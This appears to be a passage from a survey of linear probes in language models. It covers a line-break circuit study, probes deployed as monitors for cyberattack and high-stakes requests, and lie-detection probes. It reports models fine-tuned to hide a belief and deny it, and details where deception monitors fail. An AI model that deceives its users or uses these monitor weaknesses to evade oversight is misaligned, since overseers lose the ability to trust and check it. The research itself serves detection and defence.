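*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of parts working together. One of the researchers also built probes that *Hedonic Neurons* criticises. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the usual width, and determine whether the next word will fit. It receives only tokens, which vary in length, so it has to compute the character count.

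A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the activations varied with the count along more than one direction. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of their variation. The probe's direction is one along which the curve rises steadily, and it does not capture the rest of the curve's shape.

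Detecting the end of a line of text depends on the curve's shape. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, slightly offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The match is then strongest when the count is just below the width. If both numbers lay on a single straight line, their product would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

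Several attention heads produce the curve together. Each important head in the first layer attends to the last line break for a number of tokens that differs from head to head, then spreads its attention over more recent tokens. Each head's output moves almost along a straight line and gives a rough estimate of the character count, based on the number of tokens and their average length of about four characters, with a correction for longer or shorter tokens. The outputs point in different directions, so their sum traces a curve. Five of these heads together predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97.

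The heads that detect the end of a line also complement one another. One head gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain, so its output alone is not enough to detect the end of the line. The outputs of two other heads vary most over other distances, and the sum of all three outputs distinguishes every distance that matters.

Within the first layer, the heads show no synergy as the interaction formula defines it, at least for any linear readout of the residual stream, because their outputs add up there, as those of the "social security" neurons do. Interaction can arise later, when heads in the second layer refine the first estimate or when the model turns the remaining distance into a yes-or-no decision. Parts can be relevant to one another even at a point where their interaction is zero, because a sum of simple outputs can have a structure that none of them has separately.

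Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the count. Ablating the dimensions that held it raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In one passage with 42 characters in the current line, they replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line.

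Probes were useful throughout this work. The researchers trained 150 of them, one for each count, and used them to analyse what individual heads read and wrote. But their first attempt, which used only probing and patching, made little progress. They later realised they had been training probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They found the right variables with the help of an attribution graph.

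Gurnee and colleagues write that their geometric analysis, which covered one behaviour in one model, takes a lot of researcher time and becomes difficult when nobody knows in advance which variable to look for. Dictionary features are easier to find automatically, but they break a smooth curve into many small pieces and links, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". Despite all this work, they did not determine how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

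The geometry may not be typical either. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for it in three open models, using four other quantities, including the depth of nested brackets and the size of numbers. They found similar curves when a model could compute the quantity from the tokens themselves. When the model had to combine information from different positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

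### Starting from a probe's neurons

Interaction tests need far fewer runs if a probe first narrows down the neurons. For 20 neurons, a complete pairwise test takes one normal run, 20 single ablations and 190 double ablations, or 211 runs per input. Testing all the triples would add 1,140 runs. This is a small experiment even for a large model, and it can measure the model's real output instead of an approximation halfway through the network.

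The same design could supply the comparison missing from *Hedonic Neurons*. A researcher would select three equal-sized groups of neurons, one with a sparse probe, one with a pair score and one at random, then measure the damage from removing each group and the interactions within it. If the probe's neurons were mostly redundant or independent while the coalitions chosen by pair score were synergistic, the result would directly support the criticism that probing ignores cooperation.

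The probe's group would still leave out some synergistic pairs. Ranking neurons by mean difference would discard the two in the product example, for instance, before the first ablation.

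## Linear probes as detectors in use

Interventions and interaction tests matter when the aim is to explain a network. But a company that wants to find chatbot conversations that involve a planned cyberattack only needs a probe that scores those conversations high and the rest low, whether or not the chatbot uses the direction the probe found.

Some of the faults that probes have as explanations are harmless or even useful when they are used as detectors. Giving weight to a neuron that only cancels noise makes the detector more accurate. Low selectivity matters less if the probe still works on new inputs. Probes also need very little extra computation, because the chatbot has already computed the activations, while the usual alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation.

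### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using only examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots.

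A conversation has many tokens, so the probe has to combine many activations into one score. The researchers mostly used an *attention probe*, which learns two directions, $v$ and $q$:

$$s=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(v\cdot h_t),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{q\cdot h_u}}.$$

Here $v\cdot h_t$ is an ordinary linear score for token $t$, and $q$ determines how much that token counts. A plain linear probe that weights all tokens equally did nearly as well.

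The average AUROC on the new datasets was above 0.91. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%, but the probe used about a millionth of the computation.

These rates are too poor to use a probe alone when the target is rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The language model would do little better, at about 5%.

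McKenzie and colleagues recommend a *cascade*, in which the probe scores every conversation and a language model checks only the uncertain ones. For most of the language models they tried, this worked better than either method alone. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probe significantly, and with more examples it beat the best prompted language model. But they did not fine-tune the language models on the same examples, so this comparison favours the probe.

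The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers discarded conversations that GPT-4o classified as ambiguous. In a separate set of handwritten examples, the probe raised a false alarm about someone who had carried a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". It no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. The table compares some of the paper's detectors with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

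| Detector | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 |
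| Google's selected probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |

The plain linear probe did reasonably well on short prompts but missed nearly every attack hidden in a long one, because it averaged scores across all tokens. Suppose an attack of 1,000 tokens scores +5 per token, and the 900,000 tokens of harmless code around it score −1 each. The average is about −0.99, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack.

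Taking the highest moving average instead solves this problem. The probe in the second row, which does this, missed fewer than 2% of the long attacks, so the linear direction still carried the signal in long prompts. But this probe has many more chances to raise a false alarm on a long prompt. It flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

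The selected probe is nonlinear. It passes each activation through a small MLP, computes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows, and uses the highest average. It was trained only on shorter prompts; adding long ones made training 22 times as expensive.

Kramár and colleagues summarise performance as a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The error was 6.18% for the plain linear probe, 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped.

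### A probe with memory

By late 2026, a probe had clearly outperformed language models at one version of this task. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained it for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from their company, Reflection AI, and described it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). The probe applies a small nonlinear transformation to each activation and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The researchers trained it on more than a million chunks, each labelled harmful or harmless, from long sessions in which an AI agent used software tools.

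Alfano and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. The language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of harmful chunks, but it had only a prompt describing the company's policy, while the probe was trained on a million examples of that policy.

The probe led on only some kinds of input. On isolated requests, with stricter thresholds, it caught 67.6% of harmful ones and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. The language model GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% of harmful requests and flagged 0.27% of harmless ones. The probe also flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source, while none of the three language models flagged more than 0.09%.

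With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe slowed Beam's output by 4.8% when the probe shared Beam's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own processor. Reading the activations probably accounts for little of this slowdown. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that saving one layer's activations in a much smaller model caused no measurable delay for a single request.

### Plain probes against sparse autoencoders

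People can interpret many of the features in a sparse autoencoder, so one might expect a detector built on them to need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes on new inputs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they ranked the autoencoder's features by mean difference, as Gurnee and colleagues had done with neurons, and fitted a logistic regression to the top 16 or 128. They compared this with methods that used the original activations, including ordinary logistic regression and a small MLP. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B.

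One study tested whether autoencoder probes help when added to a researcher's other methods. For each task, it selected the method with the best validation score, first without the autoencoder probes and then with them, and compared the test scores. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the probes slightly lowered the average test score.

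The autoencoder did not help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. Ordinary logistic regression did better than the autoencoder probe when the researchers mislabeled some of the training examples. It also usually did better on eight tasks with altered test inputs, such as text translated into another language.

Interpretable features did help explain one of these failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for scientific equipment, and keeping only the most relevant of its eight features raised its AUROC on translated text by 0.024. But when Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to find misleading correlations in datasets, simpler methods gave similar results. This is good evidence that plain probes are hard to outperform at prediction, but it has little bearing on using dictionary features to trace circuits,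 which has a different aim.

### New datasets and new kinds of lie

A probe trained on a narrow dataset can fail badly on other data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained detectors on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions. The detectors were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections. The high-stakes probes did much better on new data, perhaps because their training examples varied more in topic, tone, length and language.

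Early evidence on truth probes was encouraging. In the online post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, mishajw trained about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat using 18 datasets, and tested each probe on the datasets it wasn't trained on. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained on the new dataset, and the best reached 92.8%. This measure is generous, though, since guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50% accuracy.

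Detecting lies is harder, because the model has to state something it believes to be false. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a model factual statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. They reported that the probe caught 96% of deceptive answers in a role-playing test and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the detector scores whole answers. Correcting the threshold lowered detection to 73.2%.

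They then trained such probes for a wider range of models. When prompts told the models to lie, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers not flagged) was 0.84. They also fine-tuned two Qwen models to hide things, for example to assume that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. Balanced accuracy on these models fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

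The threshold was part of the problem. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies above honest answers. Balanced accuracy was also at chance when a prompt made the original model hide the user's gender, so fine-tuning was not the only cause. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

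Thresholds can also produce more false alarms than intended. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports false alarms on 18.67% of harmless cases in one test with AI agents, although the threshold was meant to keep the rate below 10%. The rate stayed within the limit in two other settings.

Deception takes many forms, so a single probe may also be the wrong way to detect it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with their best general deception probe and by 0.108 when they chose a different probe for each type of deception. They made these choices with hindsight, so the second figure is closer to an upper limit.

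### Truth or obedience

A deception probe can score well by detecting something that usually accompanies deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) documented this for linear probes from earlier work, including three by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and two other models personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected false answers to simple questions. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. Users would still read the false answer, though playing a role is arguably not lying.

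Most of the probes separated these false answers from the assistant's true ones quite well. But each false answer followed a persona prompt and each true answer followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt.

They also built a test in which the true answer violates an instruction. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The choice is between "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. The table shows the AUROC for Llama with true answers as the target, so values below 0.5 mean the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful.

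| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Same, plus answers that break or follow an instruction to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

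All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the obedience test. The exception reached 0.956 but did far worse than chance on two other tests. Obeying instructions and telling the truth normally go together in a chatbot, so most training sets don't train a probe to distinguish them.

The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues built to fix this. Some of its training examples include an instruction to always answer incorrectly, so giving the true answer means disobeying. The researchers also added a third topic, the symbols of chemical elements. The earlier failures came largely from training data in which truth and obedience were correlated. Linearity was not the cause, since the new probe is still a logistic regression on one layer.

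The perfect score on the obedience test was expected because the training data addressed exactly that correlation. The improvement with persona prompts is more impressive because the probe was not trained on personas. But other correlations probably remain. With Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and on two similar tests, one for how likely an answer is and one for what a persona believes. When both answers followed the same persona prompt, its AUROC was only 0.171.
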